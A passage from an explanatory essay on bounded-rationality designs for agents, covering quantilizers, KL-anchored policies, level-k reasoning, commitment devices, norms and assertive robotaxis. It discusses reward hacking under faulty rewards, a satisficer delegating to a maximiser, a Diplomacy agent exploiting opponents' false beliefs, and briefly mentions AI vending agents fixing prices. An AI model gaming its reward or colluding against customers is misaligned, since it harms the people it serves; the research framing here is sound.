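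The effect of a given β depends on the unit of utility the designer chooses. Rewriting the same utilities as 100, 90 and 20 leaves the preferences unchanged, but at β = 1 the robot now takes the main corridor almost every time. A β that works in one application may therefore be far too loose or too strict in another.

Under logit choice, the total probability of choosing a bad option also grows with the number of bad options. Suppose the robot's planner lists 1,000 slightly different ways through the basement, each worth 2. Each one is very unlikely to be chosen, but together they now have a probability of about 20 per cent, and expected utility falls from 9.73 to 8.21 with β unchanged. An agent with a very large set of possible actions needs either a much higher β than this small example suggests or a rule that treats near-duplicates as one option.

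### Satisficing and quantilizers

Some rules limit the agent by how good an action has to be. As Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain, Herbert Simon thought that people do not usually search for the best option but satisfice, taking the first one that reaches an aspiration level. With an aspiration level α, the rule is:

choose the first action found for which *u*(*a*) ≥ α

At α = 8, the robot takes the main or the side corridor, whichever it considers first. If the search order is random, its expected value is 9.5. Unlike logit choice, the threshold guarantees the robot at least 8 by its own estimates. But the designer needs another rule for cases where no action reaches the threshold, as at α = 11. The threshold also does not determine which acceptable action the agent takes, so if its planner always lists the main corridor first, the satisficer behaves exactly like a maximiser.

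*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a satisficer for settings where the reward signal is sometimes wrong. The agent first explores until it has visited every state. It then picks uniformly at random from the states whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays. If at most *m* of the *n* states show a false reward, the threshold with the best guarantee is δ = 1 − √(*m*/*n*). With one false state in 100, that is 0.9. A maximiser goes to a false state if its observed reward is the highest, while the satisficer has only a small chance of choosing it, as long as many other states pass the threshold. When there are as many false states as states above the threshold, the guarantee provides no useful bound.

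Jessica Taylor's quantilizer replaces the fixed threshold with a share. The designer supplies a base distribution, which says how often some reference agent, such as a person, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a share *r*, and draws from those in proportion to their base probabilities. If an action straddles the boundary, only the part of its probability inside the share counts. Each action kept in full has probability

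P(*a*) = base(*a*) / *r*

and no action can have more than that. For the robot with a uniform base and *r* = 2/3, the main and side corridors each go from one third to one half.

This cap protects against harms that the designer forgot to include in the utility function. If every action has some hidden cost of zero or more, then

expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ P(*a*) × cost(*a*) ≤ (1/*r*) × Σ base(*a*) × cost(*a*)

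so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*r* times that of the base. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, an agent that draws from the top tenth can cost at most 10 times as much as the base, and one that draws from the top hundredth at most 100 times as much. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same cost limit achieves more expected utility.

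Suppose the main corridor runs past sleeping patients, and waking them does 6 units of harm that nobody told the robot about. The expected harm is 2 for choosing routes uniformly, 3 for the quantilizer, which is exactly the limit, and 6 for the maximiser. Subtracting this harm leaves the quantilizer with 6.5, the uniform chooser with 5 and the maximiser with 4.

MIRI objects to plain satisficing because a satisficer might build a maximiser to do the work, which is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base. The safety then comes from the base, and the share does not improve a bad base. If the reference agent often does harmful things that score well, the quantilizer will do them even more often.

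Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, according to MIRI. One reason is that the limit applies to each choice separately. If some harm requires ten particular choices in a row, a robot that quantilizes each one with *r* = 2/3 can be up to 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) times as likely as the base to cause it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the protection holds. Carey splits the true reward into the part the designer wrote down and a hidden part, and assumes that human demonstrations lose at most *k* on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected written reward minus *k*/*r*. If the hidden part can be positive only up to some limit, the guarantee still holds with a further deduction. Without such a limit it fails, because an excellent action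 can offset a terrible one in the average, and the quantilizer may drop the excellent action and keep the terrible one.

Carey then tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a faulty reward. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so the maximising agent fell over. The quantilizers scored higher on the true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. In the hopping task, however, only the strictest quantilizer, which learned from the top 1 per cent of human demonstrations, did substantially better than simply imitating the demonstrations. In the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, and one of those, a pinball game, was the only task for which the guarantee held. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from a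 limited sample and only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

### Staying close to an anchor

A designer may want the agent to behave like the people around it unless it has a good reason not to. Suppose the hospital's porters take the side corridor 80 per cent of the time and the other two routes 10 per cent each. The designer can use these frequencies as an anchor policy, a reference pattern of behaviour that the agent is kept close to.

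Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used such a rule for game-playing programs, with anchors trained to imitate human players. The agent picks the probabilities P that maximise

Σ P(*a*)*u*(*a*) − λ × Σ P(*a*) ln(P(*a*) / anchor(*a*))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities have moved from the anchor's. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the anchor never takes. The number λ sets the penalty for moving away from the anchor.

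At λ = 1, a robot that always takes the main corridor earns 10 but pays a penalty of 2.30, which leaves 7.70. One that copies the porters pays no penalty and scores their average utility, 8.40. The best mixture scores 9.07 after the penalty, and it follows from a simple formula:

P(*a*) ∝ anchor(*a*) × exp(*u*(*a*)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides these weights by their sum. For the robot, the weights are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.294 to 0.00003. The main corridor's higher utility raises its probability from 10 to about 25 per cent, the side corridor keeps about 75 per cent, and the basement's probability falls almost to zero. Expected utility before the penalty is 9.25.

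Logit choice is the special case of this rule in which the anchor is uniform. With *n* actions, anchor(*a*) is then 1/*n* for every action, and this constant cancels when the agent divides by the sum. The remaining weights are exp(*u*(*a*)/λ), which gives logit choice with β = 1/λ. Jacob and colleagues note that their method converges to a quantal response equilibrium in games where every player has a uniform anchor. In this equilibrium, each player makes a logit choice given that all the others do too. The noise in one player's choices can also change which actions are worthwhile for the others.

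The formula also limits the agent's loss, because its expected utility is at most λ × ln(1/anchor(best action)) below the best action's. For the robot, the limit is 2.30 and the actual loss is 0.75. With a uniform anchor, the limit becomes ln(*n*)/β, which grows with the number of options and explains why 1,000 basement routes could cause such a large loss. An anchored agent avoids this problem if its anchor gives those routes little or no probability.

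Jacob and colleagues prove that the agent's divergence from the anchor eventually stays below *D*/λ, where *D* is an upper limit on the possible rewards. This bound is loose when λ is small. With rewards of up to 10 and λ = 1, it allows a divergence of 10, while the robot's divergence is only 0.18.

The parameter λ does not cap how far a single action's probability can rise. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the basement look worth 30. With λ = 1, the anchored robot goes there almost every time, though the porters do so only one time in ten. A quantilizer with the same porters as its base and *r* = 2/3 would go there at most 15 per cent of the time, however high the false estimate was. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of utilities, so a huge error does no more damage than one just large enough to put the wrong action on top. An anchored agent also uses the size of the differences, which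 helps when its estimates are good but does harm when they are wildly wrong.

The designer may have only a learned approximation of the policy that the agent should stay close to. Suppose a trusted person would take some dangerous action once in a billion times, but a program that imitates this person has seen too few examples and gives the action a probability of one in a thousand. If the action looks 10 points better than the usual one and λ = 1, an agent anchored to the person takes it about 0.002 per cent of the time, while an agent anchored to the program takes it about 96 per cent of the time.

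*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes anchoring the agent to a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. The imitator gives each action only as much probability as is justified, even if the probabilities sum to less than 1. If the designer makes it cautious enough, the agent stays at least as close to the trusted policy as it would if it were anchored to that policy directly. But the imitator may be so uncertain that no course of action stays close to it. The agent must then be able to decline to act, so a person may have to be available to step in.

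### Depth of reasoning about others

The robot's utilities have so far depended only on its own route. When they also depend on what someone else does, a designer can limit how many steps the agent reasons about the other's reasoning. Economists call this level-*k* reasoning. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, such as choosing at random. Every higher level picks the best reply to the level just below:

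*a*ₖ = argmax *u*(*a*, *a*ₖ₋₁), over all available actions *a*

Suppose two identical robots set out at the same moment, and each loses 4 points if they meet on the same route. A level-1 robot expects the other to choose at random, so all three routes carry the same risk and it takes the main corridor. A level-2 robot expects to meet the other there, which would cut the main corridor's value to 6, so it takes the side corridor. A level-3 robot expects the other in the side corridor and goes back to the main one. From then on, odd levels take the main corridor and even levels the side corridor.

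Reasoning at a greater depth does not steadily bring the agent closer to its best choice. A level-1 and a level-2 robot avoid each other and earn 10 and 9. Two level-2 robots meet in the side corridor and earn 5 each, and two level-4 robots do no better. The depth setting fixes how the agent reasons, but the agent's loss depends on whether its partner reasons one step less and on the rule that level-0 robots follow. If level-0 robots always take the main corridor, level-1 robots take the side corridor instead, and robots at every higher level switch corridors too.

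Like the forgetful agent, a level-*k* agent chooses the best action given its beliefs. Its rationality is relaxed only if the designer has stopped it from using a better model of its partner that it already has or could work out.

### A rationality level for emotional agents

GenIA3, a general architecture for agents with emotions, has an explicit parameter for rationality. In *Towards Formal Modeling of Affective Agents in a BDI Architecture*, Alfonso, Vivancos and Botti built it as an extension of Jason, a programming platform for BDI agents. They wanted agents that simulate human behaviour and can differ, as people do, in how much emotion influences their decisions.

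A GenIA3 agent first appraises each event. In the default version, the appraisal covers how desirable the event is, how likely it is and who caused it. The appraisal produces emotions such as hope, fear or guilt, which shift the agent's mood. The program stores this mood as three numbers for pleasure, arousal and dominance. The mood drifts back towards a resting state that depends on the agent's personality.

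Mood then affects which plan the agent picks. The agent ranks the available plans twice, once without regard to its mood and once with it, and combines the two ranks:

score(plan) = *L* × rank without mood + (1 − *L*) × rank with mood

The agent carries out the plan with the lowest score. *L* is the rationality level, so at *L* = 1 mood does not affect the ranking.

Suppose the hospital robot has nearly hit someone in the main corridor, and its fearful mood ranks the empty basement first, the side corridor second and the main corridor third. If the ranking without mood follows expected utility, the robot takes the main corridor whenever *L* is above 0.5 and the basement whenever it is below. Lowering *L* from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore cuts the utility from 10 to 2. The robot could take the side corridor only when *L* is exactly 0.5, where all three routes tie. Because the rule uses only the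 order of the options, the robot would make the same choices if the basement were worth minus 1,000.

Alfonso and colleagues illustrate the architecture with two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are years in prison. One agent has a rationality level of 0.8. In the first round, it is in a neutral mood and keeps silent, but the other agent betrays it. The betrayal puts it in an excited mood, and in the second round it betrays the other agent.

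This behaviour looks human, but it is hard to reconcile with a rationality level of 0.8. Ranking the plans by expected utility would put betrayal first, as in any prisoner's dilemma. With two plans ranked 1 and 2, mood can overturn that order only if *L* is below 0.5. At 0.8, the agent could have kept silent only if the ranking without mood had the plans tied or put silence first. So the "rational" side of the scale was apparently not expected utility, and a designer who raised *L* to 1 might not get a rational baseline. The example is also a single sequence of play with no comparison agent or human judges, so it shows how the mechanism works but not that anyone would prefer the result. In *Building Emotional Agents for Strategic Decision Making*, Alfonso, Vivancos and colleagues also applied the architecture that inspired GenIA3 to other classic games, including the ultimatum game.

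### Publishing the relaxation

A partner who does not know that an agent's rationality has been relaxed may plan around wrong predictions of what the agent will do. Brännström and colleagues therefore propose that each relaxed agent publish a "cognitive theory", a specification of how its behaviour departs from pure maximising, which other agents can look up and use. They also want such specifications for people, and give as an example the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people intend to do from their attitude to an action, what they think others expect of them and whether they believe they can do it.

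The two hospital robots would clearly benefit from publishing their theories. If one publishes that it reasons at level 1, the other can take the side corridor and they will not meet. The strict responder in the ultimatum game would benefit too. But a published theory must contain enough information for others to predict what the agent will do. Neither "I take the second-best route" nor a value of β is useful to someone who does not know the robot's utilities.

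Publishing an agent's theory also helps anyone who wants to exploit the agent. Brännström and colleagues accept that an agent may keep parts of its theory private, as people may do to protect themselves from malicious parties. They don't say how another agent could check that a published theory is true. For example, an agent could announce that it keeps its promises but run a different program.

Some agents rely on a gap between what others believe about them and what they do. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the anchored rule to a seven-player strategy game in which players can't talk and have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. They replaced the single λ with a range of values, each representing a type of player who stays more or less close to human habits.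 Their agent predicts how the game will go by assuming that every player, itself included, comes from this population. It then plays with a low λ, so it maximises more than the others expect. Bakhtin and colleagues justify this by noting that the other players don't know the agent's true type. If the agent published its real λ, that would no longer be true, and it would have to recalculate its strategy for opponents who knew.

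## Keeping commitments and following norms

An agent gains nothing by announcing that it will keep its promises unless others have a reason to believe it. Suppose a supplier offers the vending agent goods on credit. The goods cost the supplier $100, and the agent can sell them for $160. The agent promises to pay $130 after delivery, so each side would gain $30. But once the goods arrive, paying would only make the agent $130 poorer. If the two will never deal again and no court will enforce the debt, an instrumentally rational agent that cares only about money will not pay. A supplier who foresees this will not deliver, and neither side will gain the $30.

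Threats fail for the same reason. A customer who owes the agent $20 can ignore its threat to spend $50 on a lawsuit if the customer knows that the agent always takes the cheaper course.

Repeated business can solve the problem without relaxing the agent's rationality. Suppose the supplier keeps delivering until the agent fails to pay, and after each delivery there is a fixed chance of another deal. The agent earns $160 once by cheating, or $30 per deal by paying. It earns more on average by paying if the chance of another deal is above about 81 per cent. The difficult cases are one-off deals, last deals and deals in which nobody can tell who cheated.

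### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example, a kidnapper wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but will have no reason to keep that promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to an act that the kidnapper could use for blackmail, or commit one in front of him. Silence then becomes the victim's best choice, so the promise is credible even though the victim is still perfectly rational.

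Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can commit people to a course of action without any outside arrangement. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating may be honest when nobody is looking, and someone with a temper may spend more on pursuing a thief than the stolen goods were worth. Both lose money in these cases, but if others can recognise their temperaments, honest people find business partners more easily and thieves avoid hot-tempered people.

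David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) describes a similar disposition without the emotions. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return, if the arrangement is reasonably fair and leaves it better off than if nobody cooperated. A straightforward maximiser cheats whenever cheating pays. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, it is also rational to act like one even when cheating would pay.

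Derek Parfit rejected that last step in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has no reason to carry them out. Parfit called this "rational irrationality" because it is rational for the man to take the drug even though his actions under its influence are irrational. If instrumental rationality applies to each action separately, Parfit is right by definition, and building such a disposition into an agent relaxes its rationality. The dispute matters little for the design, since both philosophers agree that the disposition may be worth having.

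### When a disposition pays

An agent benefits from a disposition like this only if others can detect it, the agent cannot drop it when the time comes to act on it, and its advantages outweigh its disadvantages. All three conditions are open to doubt, especially for a machine.

Detection is difficult because a cheat has every reason to imitate an honest agent. Gauthier worked out how good it has to be. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in a population, *p* the probability that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the probability that a straightforward maximiser takes in a constrained one. With the payoffs of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the average scores are

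constrained: 100 + 100*rp* − 100(1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: 100 + 200*rq*

Everyone starts from the 100 points of mutual keeping. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other gain another 100 each. One that trusts a cheat loses 100, and the cheat gains 200. Constrained maximisers therefore do better if

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

If constrained agents make up half the population, they outscore the cheats only when *p* is more than three times *q*. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, constrained agents average 130 points and cheats average 120. If *q* rises to 0.3, constrained agents average 125 and cheats 130. When only one agent in ten is constrained, *p* must be more than 11 times *q*, so honesty is hardest to establish when few agents are honest.

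Frank answers that people give themselves away because they have poor control over blushing, tone of voice and some facial muscles. He tested this with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in small groups for up to half an hour, then played a prisoner's dilemma in private and predicted one another's choices. Players whom others expected to defect did so more than twice as often as players in general. Some groups could make promises, so players may have judged one another's words as well as their faces.

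A program can easily display any expression. Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch tested whether people respond to such displays anyway, in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents on Negotiations with Humans* (2011). Participants bargained over several issues at once with an agent that expressed anger, happiness or neither, through its face or in text. Although they knew it was a computer, they conceded more to an angry agent than to a happy one, as people had done with human opponents in earlier research. Anger had the same effect in either form. The same researchers also had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against two agents with identical strategies. People cooperated more with the agent whose expressions suggested that it valued cooperation than with the one that seemed selfish.

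The agents in the second experiment differed only in their expressions, so a designer can apparently get some of the benefit of a disposition without building one, but only until people find out. Frank's argument depends on signals that a cheat cannot easily copy, and a program has to provide these through something other than its face, such as a long record of kept promises or code that others can inspect.

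An agent that others believe to be committed may still change its mind. People cannot switch off their anger at will, but a company can update its agent between the promise and the payment, and an agent that reasons well may find a case its rule doesn't cover. The company can put the rule out of its own reach, for example by giving an outsider the only key to the settings until the deal is done. That makes the promise more credible, but it also means nobody can stop the agent from keeping a promise it should never have made. For example, if the vending agents had been unable to break their price-fixing deals, their customers would have paid higher prices.

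A commitment can also do far more harm than the designer expects. Parfit imagined someone who escapes from a blackmailer by becoming known for ignoring all threats. This works until the blackmailer forgets and makes a deadly threat over something trivial. The person ignores the threat, knowing that this will kill them both. More generally, a commitment helps only against others who know about it and can still adapt their behaviour.

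### Rejecting unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, a responder committed to rejecting any offer below 40 points does well if enough proposers know this. But if the proposer has also committed to never offering more than 30, both get nothing, whereas two payoff maximisers would have reached a deal.

People playing the ultimatum game behave as if they were committed to rejecting low offers. According to Colin Camerer's survey *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time. Responders do so even in anonymous, one-off games, where a rejection earns them no reputation.

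In *The Private Rejection of Unfair Offers and Emotional Commitment* (2009), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues changed the ultimatum game to test why people reject unfair offers. Responders who rejected an offer still lost their own share, but the proposer kept theirs, so a rejection punished nobody and made the result more unequal. Between 30 and 40 per cent of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection. Yamagishi and colleagues see this as support for the idea that emotions commit people, and these responders do seem to have been unable to set their anger aside when it was useless. But rejections fell by about half once they no longer hurt the proposer, so many of the people who reject unfair offers in the ordinary game are probably responding to consequences.

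Anonymity can weaken the incentive to build a strict responder. Proposers who can't tell responders apart can only react to the average rejection rate. If one responder in 100 stops being strict, offers hardly change, and it gains by accepting low offers that the other 99 would refuse. Each responder therefore prefers to leave strictness to the others, just as each player in a public goods game prefers the others to contribute. A company that runs all 100 responders does not have this problem, because it receives the whole benefit of the better offers that strictness brings.

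### Cars that always yield

A car that always gives way to pedestrians is also committed, but its commitment makes it lose every contest. Pedestrians can easily notice this policy, and the car cannot change it. Soni and Fox (2026) discuss this as the freezing robot problem in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. People learn they can step out at any time, so the car keeps stopping and gets nowhere.

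Charles Fox and colleagues had proposed a remedy in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2018). It builds on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. In their version, sequential chicken, a pedestrian and a car approach the point where their paths cross. Each path is divided into squares, numbered down to 0. On every turn, both players simultaneously choose to advance one or two squares. They crash if both are on squares 0 or 1 at once. The model measures every outcome in seconds, so it represents the harm of a crash as *C*, the number of seconds each player would give up to avoid it.

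The solution works backwards from the crossing point. If the car is at *y* and the pedestrian at *x*, the value of the position to each of them is what they can expect at the equilibrium of a small game with four outcomes:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | V(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | V(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| **Car fast** | V(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | V(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

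Suppose both are on square 3, and yielding costs one second. If they choose the same speed, they can no longer avoid a crash, so each wants to do the opposite of the other. In the mixed equilibrium, each slows down with probability

(*C* − 1) / (2*C* − 1)

This is 40 per cent if the penalty for a crash is 3 seconds and just under 50 per cent if it is 100. Players seldom get that close, because each may also yield on any earlier turn. The contest ends once one player has yielded and the other has not, and the player who has not yielded goes first.

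As in snowdrift's mixed equilibrium, choosing at random does not lower the car's expected payoff, so carrying out its threat to keep going does not relax its rationality. But the threat is credible only because the model leaves out the option of stopping, while a real car can brake at the last moment. Soni and Fox therefore suggest that the car could threaten to come uncomfortably close instead of colliding. This imposes a much smaller penalty, and the car can do it more often.

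Earlier tests used board games, walking experiments and virtual reality. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a review, describes laboratory studies that fitted the model to people's choices with a single number, the value of avoiding a collision relative to the value of saving time. Soni and Fox ran the first test with a real vehicle, in which 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving car. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to walk in tiny steps. A passenger could stop the car by releasing a handle.

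As people came closer without either side giving way, they became more likely to slow down, roughly as the model predicts. But the model fit their behavior best when it treated a crash as only as bad as losing 3 seconds, while the car's program assumed 100. Soni and Fox think that people may have been avoiding an uncomfortable near miss, or relying on the passenger to stop the car. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the participant admitted to testing the passenger on purpose. Those participants had correctly concluded that the car would not carry out its threat.

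Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contested encounters. This figure is weak evidence about the strategy, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, which pushes the score towards an even split. The experiment also had no always-yielding car for comparison, so it does not show how much time an assertive car saves.

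Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has already made its cars less timid. Chris Ludwick, one of its directors, told Bindley (2025) in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he was past the front of it. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* gives another motive, which is that assertive cars blend in and are easier to predict.

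Nobody in these reports measured whether assertiveness made the cars more dangerous. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymos had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, though only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. The study did not compare Waymos with earlier, more timid versions, and it counted only crashes.

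Debes (2026), a retired accident reconstructionist, argues in *Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively* that a Waymo vehicle hit a child near a school because it passed a stopped car too fast. Debes calculates that the vehicle could probably have stopped just in time if it had been going 16 miles per hour instead of 17. The complaint is reasonable, but it has little to do with contests over who goes first, since a car can insist on its turn at a junction and still pass a school slowly.

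### Contracts and readable code

The rival solution leaves agents rational and lets them commit themselves by changing their own payoffs, as Schelling's kidnap victim does. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract that imposes a 150-point fine on anyone who keeps their points. If the other player gives, keeping brings 150 and giving brings 200. If the other player keeps, keeping brings −50 and giving brings zero. Giving is better in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 100.

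Code can sometimes enforce an agreement in place of a court. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One such program gives if the other's text is identical to its own, and keeps otherwise. If both players submit it, each ends with 200 points. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program keeps and the switcher gets at most 100, so neither player gains by switching.

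Even an extra space in the text would ruin this arrangement. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues avoided the problem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code is quite different.

A readable program is much like a constrained maximiser whose disposition anyone can check. Its rationality is relaxed because it gives even when keeping would earn more points, but whoever submitted it chose well. Under the contract, giving is the best action, so the agent's rationality does not need to be relaxed.

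Where contracts work, a designer has little reason to build in a disposition that sometimes harms the agent. But someone has to notice a breach of the contract and someone has to enforce the penalty, and the people who write it have to foresee what might go wrong. A ten-line program is easy to read, but a neural network with billions of parameters is very hard to read. A partner also has to know that the program it read is the one that is running. Blackmailers can use the same tools to make threats credible. And many dealings are too brief or trivial for a contract, such as when two robots meet at a door.

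### Norms as costs, constraints or replacements

Agents that meet briefly often rely on norms, such as letting people out of a lift before getting in. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen thought that people often choose by a "logic of appropriateness", asking what sort of situation they are in, who they are, and what someone like them does in it. March and Olsen contrasted this with a logic of consequences, in which people list their options, predict the results and pick the best.

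An agent's designer can use a norm in three ways:

- **As a cost.** The agent maximises *u*(*a*) minus a fixed amount *c* if action *a* breaks the norm.
- **As a constraint.** The agent maximises *u*(*a*) over the actions that break no norm.
- **As a replacement.** The agent picks the action that is most usual for its role and situation, and does not consult *u* at all.

The table applies them to the vending agent's refunds. Ignoring a complaint has an expected cost of $1, as before. The agent in the first column counts breaking a norm as an additional $5 cost.

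| Situation | Cost | Constraint | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It owes a customer $2 | Pays | Pays | Pays if shopkeepers usually do |
| It owes a customer $50 | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays if shopkeepers usually do |
| Other shops stop giving refunds | Still pays small ones | Still pays | Stops paying |
| It can't afford both a refund and a supplier's bill | Leaves the debt that is cheaper to leave | Has no permitted action | Does what shopkeepers usually do |

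Writing the $5 into the agent's utility function changes its goal, whereas adding a constraint relaxes its rationality. If the designer replaces the maximiser, they can still measure how much money the agent makes, but they can't switch the maximiser back on, so they must build a separate agent as the rational baseline.

In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (1998), March and Olsen considered several ways their two logics might fit together, without committing to one. People may follow whichever logic gives the clearer answer. They may use one logic to set limits and the other to choose within them. Or they may adopt a rule for its results and keep following it after it has become part of who they are.

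Dignum, Hofstede and Prada (2014), in *From Autistic to Social Agents*, want social motives at the centre of an agent's design and think that adding a social module to a BDI agent is not enough. Their example is a conference reviewer with a deadline. Reviewing takes a lot of time and lateness brings little punishment, so if reviewers only weighed costs against benefits, many would be late. They think most reviewers are on time because that is the norm, most others follow it, and they want to be respectable members of the committee. It is acceptable for a reviewer to be late because their partner is in hospital, but not because they have to go to a party.

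An economist could object that wanting to be respectable is a goal, and count the loss of respect as a disadvantage of being late. If nobody can find out who was late, a reviewer who only wants respect will miss the deadline, but one who follows the norm for its own sake will still meet it. Dignum and colleagues mention both motives without separating them.

Dignum and colleagues propose an agent with four basic motives, taken from the psychologist David McClelland: achievement, power, affiliation with others, and avoidance of unpleasant or unfamiliar situations. They think most BDI agents have only the first. The new agent would act mostly from habit, following norms instead of maximising in routine cases. At half past twelve, for example, it would go to the canteen because it is hungry and its colleagues are going too. In more important or difficult cases it would deliberate, treating norms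 as considerations to weigh, and might break one to uphold a value it ranks higher. Dignum and colleagues recognise that the agent needs a good way to tell these cases apart, but they do not supply one.

In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Virginia Dignum (2022) criticises the rational view of AI more broadly. She grants that it is simple, general and good at producing testable predictions, but argues that it suits tasks in which an agent can get all the information it needs. In social life, she argues, nobody fully knows the utility function the agent is supposed to optimise. She draws on feminist ethics and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people's identity depends on their connections with others. She also takes from work on medical ethics the rule that breaking an ethical principle is justifiable if doing so will probably strengthen communal relationships.

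An unknown utility function is a good reason to distrust a maximiser, but it doesn't show that relationships should guide the agent instead, because a quantilizer is another response to the same problem. The rule about communal relationships also requires the agent to predict the effects of its actions, much as a maximiser with a different goal would. Dignum gives no procedure for choosing actions, and most of her argument concerns people. She holds that the people who build and use a system are responsible for acting ethically, not the system.

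### Rationality as one norm among many

A group led by Joel Leibo at Google DeepMind would remove utility from the explanation altogether. The group published its theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), and Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, develop it as an alternative to rational choice. They treat a person as an actor who plays that person, with something like a language model in the brain to predict what the character does next. The network *p* takes in a text and continues it with an action:

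*a* ~ *p*( · | observation, relevant memories, answers to earlier questions)

In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If the text adds that she is hungry and likes apples, she probably eats the apple. If it also adds that her friend Bob has asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. Nobody has to specify how much she values apples or Bob.

The theory defines a norm as behaviour encouraged by a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval. Leibo and colleagues count maximising as one such norm. Economists and managers learn to list options, estimate the results and choose the best, and their colleagues criticise them if they don't. The network processes a goal as just another piece of text, so if it is instructed to maximise quarterly profits, it continues with what profit-seeking businesses do.

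On this view, the language models in the vending competition may have been playing a ruthless trader without calculating much. A designer could test this by keeping the profit instruction the same and changing the description of the agent's role. If the agent then started paying refunds, both the role and the goal had affected its behavior.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rational choice because it has a single mechanism and doesn't need a utility function supplied from outside. But the modeller must instead supply a trained network with an enormous number of parameters, and the choice of training text may matter as much as the choice of utilities does in rational choice. The theory is also hard to refute because such a network can learn to continue any pattern, just as rational choice is hard to refute if the utility function can give 1 to whatever the agent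 does.

Some of their better evidence comes from research on Hadza bow makers, who produce effective hunting bows without understanding some of the trade-offs in the design. The bow makers mostly explain their choices by saying that this is the Hadza way or what the elders taught them. The research shows that people can do well by following custom, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes compare results.

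### Conflicting and harmful norms

Driverless cars regularly face conflicting rules. In Ludwick's example, a delivery truck has stopped in the lane. A driver should not cross a double yellow line, but should not obstruct traffic either. A car that treated both rules as absolute would have no permitted action. Waymo's cars now go round the truck, as most people would.

An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), gives the example of a police officer who waves traffic through against the signal. The US road safety regulator warned in July of a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. The piece calls on manufacturers to identify such conflicts in advance, demonstrate what the car will do in each, and give authorised people a reliable way to intervene.

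For the car, this means ranking its norms before it sets out. Dignum and colleagues would let the agent's values decide the order. Leibo and colleagues instead separate explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, which they have absorbed by repetition and often can't explain. When the two conflict, people usually follow the implicit one. Leibo and colleagues compare this with language models, where changing the network's weights alters behaviour more reliably than an instruction in the prompt does. A car that had learned to drive by imitating people might therefore roll through stop signs even if told to stop. Bindley heard second-hand of a Waymo car doing this, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

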